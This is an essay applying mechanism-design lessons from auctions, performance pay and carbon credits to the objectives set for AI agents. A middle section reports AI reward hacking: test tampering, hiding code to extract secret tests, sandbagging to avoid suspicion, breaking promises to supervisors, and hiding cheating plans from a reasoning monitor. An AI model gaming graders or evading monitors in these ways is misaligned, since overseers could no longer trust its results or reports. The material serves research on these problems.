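# What failed auctions, emissions markets and performance pay teach about setting objectives for many AI agents

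## What a mechanism is, and what its theory assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. In an auction, for example, bidders name prices, and the rules determine who gets the item and who pays what. Carbon credit schemes, which pay for emission cuts, and bonus plans are also mechanisms. The designer is whoever sets the rules, such as a government, an employer or the operator of an online marketplace. The participants have mostly been people and firms, but they now include AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal.

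Leonid Hurwicz founded mechanism design in 1960 with a very general definition of a mechanism. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's Nobel prize in economics, he treated a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The definition covers markets, votes and planning offices, so economists could compare how well each works on the same problem.

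### Private information

The problem is usually private information. A seller does not know what an item is worth to each buyer, and a regulator does not know what it would cost a factory to pollute less. The designer can ask, but participants consider how their answers will affect what they pay or receive.

An example in the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) shows how private information can prevent worthwhile trades. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a higher price on the rest. Peter 
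offers a little less than it is worth to him for the same reason. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. They make 56% of the trades that would have benefited both and get 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can do better here.

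### An auction in which honesty pays

Some rules do remove the reason to shade. Suppose three bidders want one item, which is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. Each submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so economists call this a second-price auction. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. Ben and Cleo get nothing and pay nothing.

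Ana cannot do better with a different bid. If she bids 8 or 20, she still wins and pays 7, because Ben's bid sets the price. If she bids 6, Ben wins the item and she loses her gain of 3. Ben cannot do better either. Any bid below 10 still loses, and a bid of 11 wins him an item worth 7 to him at a price of 10.

In general, let *v* be a bidder's value and *p* the highest bid among the others. Winning brings *v* − *p* and losing brings 0, so the bidder should want to win exactly when *v* is greater than *p*. Bidding *v* achieves that for every possible *p*. Any other bid changes the result only when *p* falls between that bid and *v*. The bidder then misses a profit if the bid was below *v*, or wins at a loss if it was above. Ana therefore doesn't need to predict Ben's bid. In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, where the winner pays their own bid, she would want to bid just over 7 and would have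 to guess what Ben will bid.

Rules are incentive compatible when each participant's best choice is to report honestly, or to act as the designer intends. Hurwicz's original 1972 definition required honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Economists also use a looser definition, which requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others and provided the others are honest too.

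The price of 7 also equals what everyone else loses because Ana takes part, since without her Ben would have had an item worth 7 to him. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves used the same idea in the early 1970s to get honest answers about shared projects such as a bridge, although the payments they proposed generally do not add up to the cost of the bridge. Where money can't change hands, honest answers are usually hard to get. Allan Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that in quite general conditions the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship, where one pre-selected person always gets their favourite option.

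### The revelation principle

There are endlessly many possible mechanisms, and a designer cannot try them all. The revelation principle cuts the search down. It states that an incentive compatible mechanism in which participants simply report their private information can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by departing alone.)

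The ordinary sealed-bid sale shows why. With three bidders whose values fall evenly between zero and some maximum, each does best to bid two-thirds of their value if the others do the same. Suppose each bidder instead tells a machine a value, and the machine bids two-thirds of it. A bidder who lies only makes the machine submit a different bid, which the bidder could have made in the original sale but had no reason to. So honesty is best, and the item goes to the same person at the same price as before, because the machine now lowers the bids as the bidders did themselves.

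The principle guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but there may also be bad ones. Even the second-price auction has them. If Ben bids 20 while Ana and Cleo bid 0, Ben wins and pays nothing. Ana could take the item only by bidding above 20 and paying 20, so nobody gains by changing only their own bid. But the item goes to the wrong person and the seller earns nothing. In 1977, Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can rule out such equilibria.

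### What the argument takes for granted

The case for honest bidding depends on six assumptions. At least one of them was false in each of the well-known failures of auctions, carbon credits and bonus schemes.

- Participants act separately. If Ana pays Ben 1 to bid nothing, the price drops from 7 to 4. Ana is 2 better off, Ben is 1 better off, and the seller is out by 3.
- Their number is fixed. If Ben never turns up, Ana pays 4. If Cleo stays away too, Ana pays the reserve price, which is the lowest price at which the seller will sell, or nothing if the seller set none.
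- Each participant has one identity. A false-name bid is a bid made under an extra identity that the same participant controls. A seller who slips in a bid of 9 under an invented name takes 2 more from Ana, and buyers can profit from extra names in some sales of several items.
- Nothing outside the game matters. Ben loses nothing by bidding 9 if he is sure that Ana will bid 10, and this raises her price by 2. The theory gives him no reason to do it, but a Ben who competes with Ana in some other market has one.
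- The designer can measure the outcome. Who holds the item and who has paid are plain facts. Good work is harder to observe, and so is pollution that did not happen.
- Someone enforces the rules. Ana has to pay her 7, and the seller has to keep to the second price.

When designers can't measure what they want, they reward a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes a worse guide once it is a target. This happens because participants find ways to raise the number without raising what it stood for.

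The assumption that economists most often leave unstated is that the rules will be enforced. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) objected to the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself, which is true only when participants are limited to permitted moves. They actually play what he called the "true game", which includes forbidden moves, so a rule holds only if breaking it is less attractive than keeping it. Somebody must also have the money, information and legal authority to carry out what the rules promise.

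The designer can cheat as well. A seller who opens Ana's envelope and sees a 10 can claim that someone else bid 9.99, and Ana cannot check. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports a proof by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li that no revenue-maximizing auction can have sealed bids, make honesty a dominant strategy and leave the seller no profitable way to cheat undetected all at once.

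### Klemperer's complaint

*What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) argues that real auctions fail for elementary reasons: bidders collude, too few of them turn up, or a strong bidder scares off the weak ones. Most auction theory had assumed a fixed number of bidders who do not cooperate, and had refined other points that Klemperer considered of secondary importance for anyone running an auction. The honesty result gives a seller little protection against these problems. New Zealand once held a second-price auction in which the top bid was NZ$7 million and the next highest only NZ$5,000, so the government collected just NZ$5,000.

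The best evidence for the complaint is how small one much-studied effect was compared with the differences in what real auctions raised. Theorists had worked hard on the case where bidders' private estimates of an item's value are correlated, because an open auction with rising prices should then earn more than a sealed one. Klemperer (2002), in *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, reckoned that this effect might explain why a sale of mobile-phone licences raised 640 euros per head of population instead of 650. Six European countries sold very similar licences in 2000, and revenues ranged from 20 to 650 euros per head. A fall in telecom shares that year explains part of the spread, but Klemperer valued the licences at 300 euros or more per head in all six countries.

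These are case comparisons, and Klemperer was not a neutral observer, since he was the principal auction theorist advising on the British sale that raised 650 euros per head. He also acknowledged that theorists had not entirely ignored collusion and entry, but no refinement of the standard theory comes near explaining a thirtyfold difference. Klemperer thought that most auctions work extremely well, and that the format may hardly matter where many bidders can enter easily. Spain awarded its licences through an administrative contest instead of an auction and got 13 euros per head.

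### Why a designer of AI agents might care

Companies are starting to deploy AI agents that buy, sell, bid and divide up work among themselves, and someone has to write the rules for these interactions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points to two methods from mechanism design, which are limiting the possible outcomes and paying for the conduct the designer wants. Hurwicz treated participants' preferences as part of the environment, so the designer could change only the permitted moves and their consequences. Unlike a government, a company that trains and instructs an AI agent can also set much of the agent's objective, meaning what it is trained or instructed to achieve.

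Theorems about rational bidders may not apply to language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises this question about mechanisms with a proven honesty guarantee, and Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested it on the second-price auction. They gave each of three AI bidders a random value between 0 and 49. All four models they tried bid too low on average, by between 0.5 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 5.3 (Gemma 3 27B), whereas people in the same auction tend to bid too high. They then ran the sale as a rising-clock auction, where a bidder only has to decide at each price whether to stay in. Gemma's average shortfall fell to 0.3, but that of Gemini 2.0 Flash only fell from 1.6 to 1.2.

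The researchers chose these old models because they still made mistakes; more capable ones already bid close to their values. So failing to see the best move is probably becoming less of a problem. This doesn't apply when one of the six assumptions fails, since a bidder that can work out why honest bidding is best can presumably also work out when it isn't.

### Three things that people call an AI agent's incentive

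A human bidder's incentive is roughly the money, but for an AI agent the word "incentive" covers three separate things. A designer who confuses them may try to fix the wrong one.

The reward used in training shapes the model itself. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to run a firm that steadies a simulated market prone to ruinous price-cutting. With the trained firm present, 68% of its ordinary competitors survived, compared with none without the training. The trained firm behaves this way without being offered anything at the time.

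Experimenters commonly tell an AI agent in its prompt what an item is worth to it, then use that figure as the agent's value for the item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that this fits poorly with classical theory, which assumes each participant's preferences are fixed, because the same model ranks options differently under different prompts. In deployment, an agent's instructions can change from one day to the next.

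The payoff a market offers is the sense closest to the economist's. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) kept the AI agents and tasks the same and changed only the pay rule. The agents put less into improving their skills under a flat fee and more over time under performance-linked pay. The size of the response depended on how noisy and lasting their reputations were.

A market payoff acts on an AI agent only through the other two. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that fines and liability can steer an AI agent that did not encounter them in training, if they help or hinder its goals and it learns of them. Mentioning a reward may have no effect. In 240 runs, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while a policy that allocated resources by task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%,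 at 4.8 times the cost. That increase seems to reflect added capability more than added motivation, so it is weak evidence that AI agents work harder for pay.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising its fee minus its costs, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the AI agent with the company that provides it. The company receives the fee, and can respond by retraining the AI agent or rewriting its instructions.

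Suppose that Ben sends an AI agent to bid for him in a second-price auction and tells it only to make sure of winning. It bids 20, wins, and pays the second-highest bid of 10 for an item worth 7 to Ben. The auction is still incentive compatible for any bidder whose objective is to maximize value minus price, so the fault is in Ben's instruction, and no change to the payment rule would correct it.

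## Paying for a measurable stand-in

Ben's AI agent overpaid because he told it to win without mentioning the price. He could have added the price, but many employers can't fix their instructions so easily, because they can measure only part of what they want. A school district can count right answers on a test but can't measure curiosity well. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out how to pay people whose work can be only partly measured, and found that a strong bonus for the measurable part can be worse than no bonus.

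### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, sought to explain why most employees get a fixed wage when theory predicted that employers would tie pay to any good measure of output. Similarly, homeowners rarely put a lateness penalty in a remodelling contract, although delays are common and such penalties are routine in commercial construction.

In the model, a worker spends *t*₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ hours on one the employer can't. The work is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the employer, and it is worth nothing if the worker neglects the unmeasured task. Pay is α*x* + β, where *x* is the measured result (*t*₁ plus random noise), α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed part. The burden on the worker, *C*, depends only on total hours, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. Working is no burden up to a certain number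 of hours, but each hour beyond that needs a reward.

Uncertain pay is worth less to a worker who dislikes risk. If *r* measures that dislike and σ² is the variance of the noise, the job is worth

α*t*₁ + β − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*r*α²σ²

to the worker, and *B* − α*t*₁ − β to the employer. The two add up to *B* − *C* − ½*r*α²σ². The fixed part cancels because it only moves money from one side to the other, so the question is which α makes this total largest.

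If the bonus rate α is positive, only hours on the measured task earn money, so the worker drops the other task and *B* falls to zero. If α is negative, the worker avoids the measured task instead. If α is zero, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will adopt the best split if the employer asks for it. The best bonus rate is therefore zero, even when the worker is indifferent to risk and the measure is perfectly accurate.

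Suppose a day's work is worth 4√(*t*₁·*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the hours spent on two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker will willingly work six hours for a fixed wage, so the employer asks for three hours on each task and gets 4√(3·3) = 12. A bonus on the measured task might persuade the worker to stay for ten hours, but the worker would spend all ten on that task, producing 4√(10·0) = 0. If the employer could measure both tasks, it could get five hours on each, worth 4√(5·5) = 20.

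The total collapse comes from assuming that the tasks compete hour for hour. In the more general version, the best rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²*c*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. One more measured hour displaces *k* unmeasured hours, and *c* is the rate at which additional measured hours get harder for the worker. If there is no noise, a measured hour is worth 10, an unmeasured hour is worth 12, and *k* is 0.5, the right bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 per hour. It falls to zero if an unmeasured hour is worth 20. If the tasks help each other, so that *k* is negative, the bonus should be more than 10.

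Changing the job can work better than changing the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer with many tasks and two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to the other. Ownership can also help. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, whereas managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Franchisees also own the long-run value of the restaurant, so they have a reason not to run it down to raise this month's takings.

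### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, judged its branches by how many products each customer household held, and promoted a goal of eight in its slogan. Managers could dismiss branch staff who missed their sales targets. According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, managers called these targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

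The bank wanted customers who would use and pay for more services, but it measured the number of accounts. Employees opened accounts without asking the customers, briefly moved customers' money into them so that they looked active, and made up email addresses to enrol people in online banking. By the bank's own estimates, set out in a 2016 order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, customers may not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications. These brought in about $2.4 million in fees, an average of little more than a dollar each. The bank had dismissed some 5,300 employees over about five years while keeping the targets.

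Wells Fargo paid $185 million to the Bureau, another federal regulator and Los Angeles in 2016. A wider review in 2017 raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted that its pressure on staff had led thousands of them to supply products under false pretences or without consent. It had also boasted to investors about the number of products per household, so its executives had their own reasons to want that number to be high.

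The multitask model explains only part of this. It predicts that staff would push accounts on people who had little use for them, as many did. Opening an account in secret is different, because the employee raises the measure without doing even the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that such manipulation affects the best bonus much as noise does, so the bonus should be weaker when the measure is easier to manipulate.

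The bank dropped its product sales targets in October 2016 and later based bonuses more on customer service and on whether customers used their accounts. Customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts that October than a year before. The scandal itself must have driven many people away, so the drop isn't a reliable estimate of how many earlier accounts had been fake.

### Teachers who changed the answers

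Two years before Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper used teaching as its main example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina had given pupils answers to a state test. Nobody knew how common this was until Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for it in Chicago. Their *Rotten Apples* (2003) examined the multiple-choice tests that children in grades 3 to 7 took between 1993 and 2000.

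Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that rarely occur together in a classroom without cheating. One is a class whose scores jump one year and fall back the next, when the children have a different teacher. The other is an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils sharing the same run of answers, or children getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher who fills in the same block of answers on a dozen sheets produces both signs. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. The true share could be higher because their method can't detect a teacher who gives the class extra time.

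In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils read at the national norm, and to hold back children who failed the test in certain grades. Cheating then rose in the weaker classrooms, which were most at risk. In 2002 the school district had outsiders retest more than a hundred classes. Scores in the classes suspected of cheating fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes that the researchers had identified as well taught kept their gains.

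### When performance pay worked

Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen in the mid-1990s. Edward Lazear, in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest seems to have come from faster workers joining or staying. A given worker's pay rose by about 10%, so both the company and its workers gained.

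Installers could have rushed their work, because the pay scheme did not measure quality. But a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or cracks, and the company knew who had fitted it. Safelite made that installer redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass. With this penalty, the pay scheme covered nearly everything the company wanted.

Teaching is harder to measure, yet bonuses for test scores worked in a large trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) compared 200 rural government schools that offered bonuses with 100 that didn't. The bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonuses, and on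 questions testing both understanding and rote learning. Muralidharan later found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics.

Chicago and Andhra Pradesh both rewarded test scores, so the choice of proxy can't explain the difference. Control over the proxy probably does, since Chicago's teachers handled their own pupils' answer sheets, whereas an independent organisation ran the Indian tests. Indian teachers also had a lot of slack, so they could do more for the tested subjects without taking time from the others. About a quarter of them were absent on a typical day, and although the bonuses didn't change that, those who came gave more extra classes and practice tests. A child who reads better also learns more science, which corresponds to a negative *k* in the formula.

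The stakes also differed, since a 3% bonus is a weaker reason to cheat than the threat of losing a job. The places compared differ in many other ways too. Outside control of the test is also not enough by itself. In a Kenyan trial that Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported in 2010, teachers could win prizes for their pupils' results on official exams. The teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, and scores rose on some of the rewarded exams, but the gains did not last once the prizes ended.

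### AI agents and the tests that grade them

Companies now train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. For programming, the grader is often a set of automated tests. The designer wants working code but rewards code that passes the tests. If the model can read or edit the tests, it can pass them without writing working code, just as Chicago teachers with access to the answer sheets could raise scores without improving what students learned.

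Many models have exploited this. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that one reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely writing expected test results into their code, training on the test set or playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on models trained in four small games that each had a loophole, one of them a flawed proxy. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

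More capable models still do this. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its interim submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. This resembles sandbagging, where a system performs below its ability in a test.

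A model that has learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, is a fairly contained problem. It is more worrying if the model has learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is hard to spot because the model behaves just as its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader liked one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, liked the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows which party the model follows. The documents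 described only what each party liked, so the models had no example of an AI to imitate.

They applied this to four snapshots of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The later snapshots sided with the grader more. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and the leadership, the model's preference for one over the other changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to anything it had read.

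They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
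|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot's rate was close to 87% before it read any documents. It could keep a promise, and mostly did when it had learned that honesty scored well.

The same test picked out two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by rewarding them for passing tests they could edit. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

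This finding may not generalize. The upward trend comes from a single training run of one model family on short programming tasks, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it has had. Højmark and colleagues had also warned that a null result on a new model could occur because the model had not absorbed the content of the documents.

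### How training spreads habits that nobody rewarded

A grader can strengthen conduct that its designer never thought about. Suppose that a model edits the tests in 20% of its attempts, and that these attempts earn an average reward of 0.9 while the rest earn 0.5. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves editing tests rises to 0.18/0.58, or 31%, and after another round to 45%. In general, the change in a trait's average equals its covariance with reward divided by the average reward, a rule known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation.

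A trait can spread without causing the reward. If the attempts that edit tests also happen to have boastful summaries, boasting will spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this in a toy model where reward depended on a hidden quality and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not change if none of the available actions displayed it.

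Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns this kind of accounting into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, a question people had mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. A trick that works in a single environment becomes more common only when the model trains there, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps earn reward almost everywhere. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training let reward-seeking win even when it was very rare at the start.

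This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to train away reward hacking by adding more kinds of task. So far it rests more on theory and simplified models than on measurements of frontier systems. But it fits the o3 results, and the Olmo result may fit too if that model's training was narrower.

### Looking for a flat wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy relies on a willingness to work that the employer did not create. Their worker puts in six useful hours for a fixed wage because a certain amount of work is no burden. Without that willingness, the worker would put in no hours, and the value in the example would fall from 12 to 0.

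A model's nearest equivalent is the set of habits it learns from its initial training text and from worked examples of good answers, before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic, a research group, studies how far these habits shape the model's later behaviour. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, and so becomes more common. If this also happens in large models, developers have a strong reason to establish good habits before that stage.

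A flat wage doesn't carry over well to AI training, because common training methods compare a model's attempts with one another. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing, so a flat reward amounts to not training on that task. This protects whatever good habits the model has, but the developer gives up the gain in skill. At Safelite, the comparable gain was a 44% rise in productivity. Giving that up may be sensible for honesty or for advice to someone in distress, but it is a poor trade for arithmetic, where the grader can check everything that matters.

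Catching a bad target early also matters more with a model than with employees. When Wells Fargo dropped its targets, its staff lost their reason to open fake accounts. A model's learned behavior is stored in its parameters, so it remains after the rewards stop. A company that finds reward hacking in a deployed AI agent would have to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

Developers can also try to train the missing motives directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. Results improved on over 80% of more than 50 evaluations not used in training, by over 9 points on average. This is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised what its grader rewarded in those situations shouldn't improve so widely. However, the grader's rating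 of truthfulness is itself a proxy, and a reward-seeking model would also do well on evaluations that it recognised as evaluations. Testing these models with the contrasting-documents method would help to show whether they had learned the intended motives or were seeking reward.

A different approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unintended behaviour is allowed. Training then does less to teach the model to defy its developers when defiance is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial fix that can still leave undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

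Dividing the job may carry over to AI agents better than making pay depend less on measured results. A developer could train one model hard on tests that cover nearly everything the developer wants from it, and give the tasks with no good measure to another model that never had that training. Nobody has to invent a motive for this, although the second model still needs decent habits.

### More measures

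The multitask model shows when adding another measure helps to fix a bad proxy. Suppose the employer in the example can also measure the second task. If both tasks pay the same rate, the worker will put in ten hours and split them as asked, and value rises to 20. If one task pays even slightly more, all ten hours go to it and value falls back to 0. Real workers react less sharply to differences in pay, but the rates still have to be about right. If a third essential task remains unmeasured, paying for the first two just draws time away from it.

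Safelite succeeded because one extra rule, making installers pay for bad work, closed the only large gap. Designers of AI agents can sometimes do the same. If a model passes tests by editing them, designers can remove that one exploit, with little downside, by blocking the model's access to the test files, much as the Indian trial kept its exams away from teachers.

Putting every new warning sign into the reward is risky. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read an AI agent's written reasoning, in which the agent often said that it planned to cheat. This was a good way to catch cheating until they also penalised the agent for such statements. The agent then kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

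Wider measurement has a more basic limit when the model is a reward-seeker. If the model correctly predicts what each grader will reward, it gets full marks on every measure, and training has nothing to penalise. The new measures do improve its conduct where they apply, which may be enough for a company that needs only those tasks done. But they don't establish what the model will do where nobody is grading.

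Designers can get some evidence of whether a reward produces real improvement by keeping some measures out of it, as the Indian researchers did when they tested students in science and social studies without paying teachers for those results. The teachers knew which subjects they were paid for, so better results in the others were good evidence of real learning. An AI agent may instead guess that everything is a test. When researchers put a grader's wishes and a user's wishes side by side in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

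## Credits for beating a baseline

The Indian researchers could tell what their bonuses achieved because they also tested schools that paid none. Most schemes that reward improvement have no such comparison group. They pay for the difference between what happened and a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The people being paid often supply the figures behind that estimate. Carbon credits are the best-studied example.

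### Caps and credits

Suppose a government caps carbon dioxide emissions by issuing 100 permits a year, and every factory must hand in one permit for each tonne it emits. Factories may trade permits. A factory that sells ten has to emit ten tonnes less, so the total stays at 100 tonnes regardless of what any factory would have emitted without the cap.

Unlike permits, credits go to factories outside the cap, often in other countries. Such a factory receives one credit for each tonne its emissions fall below its baseline. A factory under the cap can buy a credit and emit one tonne more than its permits allow. Total emissions stay the same only if the seller's cut was additional, meaning it would not have happened without the payment.

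Suppose a seller has a baseline of *B*, would have emitted *U* without the scheme, and actually emits *E*. It receives *B* − *E* credits for a real cut of *U* − *E*, so it gets *B* − *U* credits too many. For example, a factory with a baseline of 100 tonnes that would have emitted 80 but emits 70 sells 30 credits for a 10-tonne cut. Once buyers use those credits to emit 30 more tonnes, the world's emissions are 20 tonnes higher than without the scheme.

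A regulator can measure *E*, but nobody can observe *U*. A factory can therefore profit without cleaning up, either by raising *B* or by joining when it already expects *U* to be below *B*. Economists call the first moral hazard and the second adverse selection. If *B* is instead below *U*, some of the factory's cuts earn it nothing.

The largest credit scheme has been the Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It has issued about 2.2 billion credits, which polluters in rich countries could buy from projects in developing countries. A project's developer proposed the baseline, an outside auditor checked it and a United Nations board approved it.

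### Waste worth more than the product

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce an unwanted gas, HFC-23. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, worked out what this meant for a typical plant when credits sold for €10:

- A kilogram of refrigerant came with about 0.03 kg of HFC-23.
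- That was equivalent to 351 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.351 credits, worth €3.51.
- Destroying the gas cost about €0.09.
- The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60.

The plant cleared €3.42 on the waste, more than twice what it got for the product.

Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned €117,000 in credits and cost about €2,950. A plant that avoided making the tonne by running its process more carefully earned no credits. Making the gas and destroying it was therefore more profitable than avoiding it whenever 11,700 times the credit price exceeded €2,950 plus the cost of the wasted materials. If the materials cost little, a credit price of about €0.25 was enough. DuPont's American plant kept its waste down to 1.3% of output. At that rate, a kilogram of refrigerant would have earned €1.52 in credits, compared with €3.51 at a plant with 3% waste.

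Producers could even profit by making refrigerant and throwing it away. If a kilogram cost €1.60 to make, this required a credit price above €4.81, the point at which 0.351 times that price equals €1.69.

The board saw the danger early and admitted only plants that had been running for three years in the early 2000s. In most cases it limited their credits to the highest output of those years and a waste rate of at most 3%. But the plants' owners could anticipate the scheme during those years. Wara found that participants' output grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, compared with the 33% analysts had expected, and that their reported waste rates averaged 2.99%, just under the limit.

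Wara called this evidence circumstantial. The waste rate is especially weak evidence, because the board had chosen 3% as a rough average of what such plants reported. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) gives an average of 3.2% for twelve of the plants in 2002, before their owners knew about the scheme. Lambert Schneider found better evidence in 2011. Two plants had produced less waste gas during periods when the rules did not let them claim credits.

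The scheme was also a very expensive way to get rid of the gas. The nineteen participating plants expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at €10 each. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year. A government could have ordered its plants to destroy the gas, but they would then have stopped earning credits, because cuts required by law did not count as voluntary. China instead taxed the credit revenue at 65%. On the arithmetic above, the tax raised the credit price at which plants could profit from throwing refrigerant away to about €14 (Wara put it at €15). Calel, in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that the trouble came from a deeper institutional failure, which a better baseline would not fix.

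The board suspended the crediting method in 2010. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the campaign group that had asked for a revision, the board's technical panel had confirmed major loopholes. A later version credited a waste rate of only 1%, lower than even DuPont had managed, so a plant could no longer gain by running its process badly. New Zealand then barred its companies from using these credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same from April 2013. With few buyers left, most plants stopped claiming credits and never applied the new method, so although it looks right in theory, it was hardly tested.

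### Russian plants and loose caps

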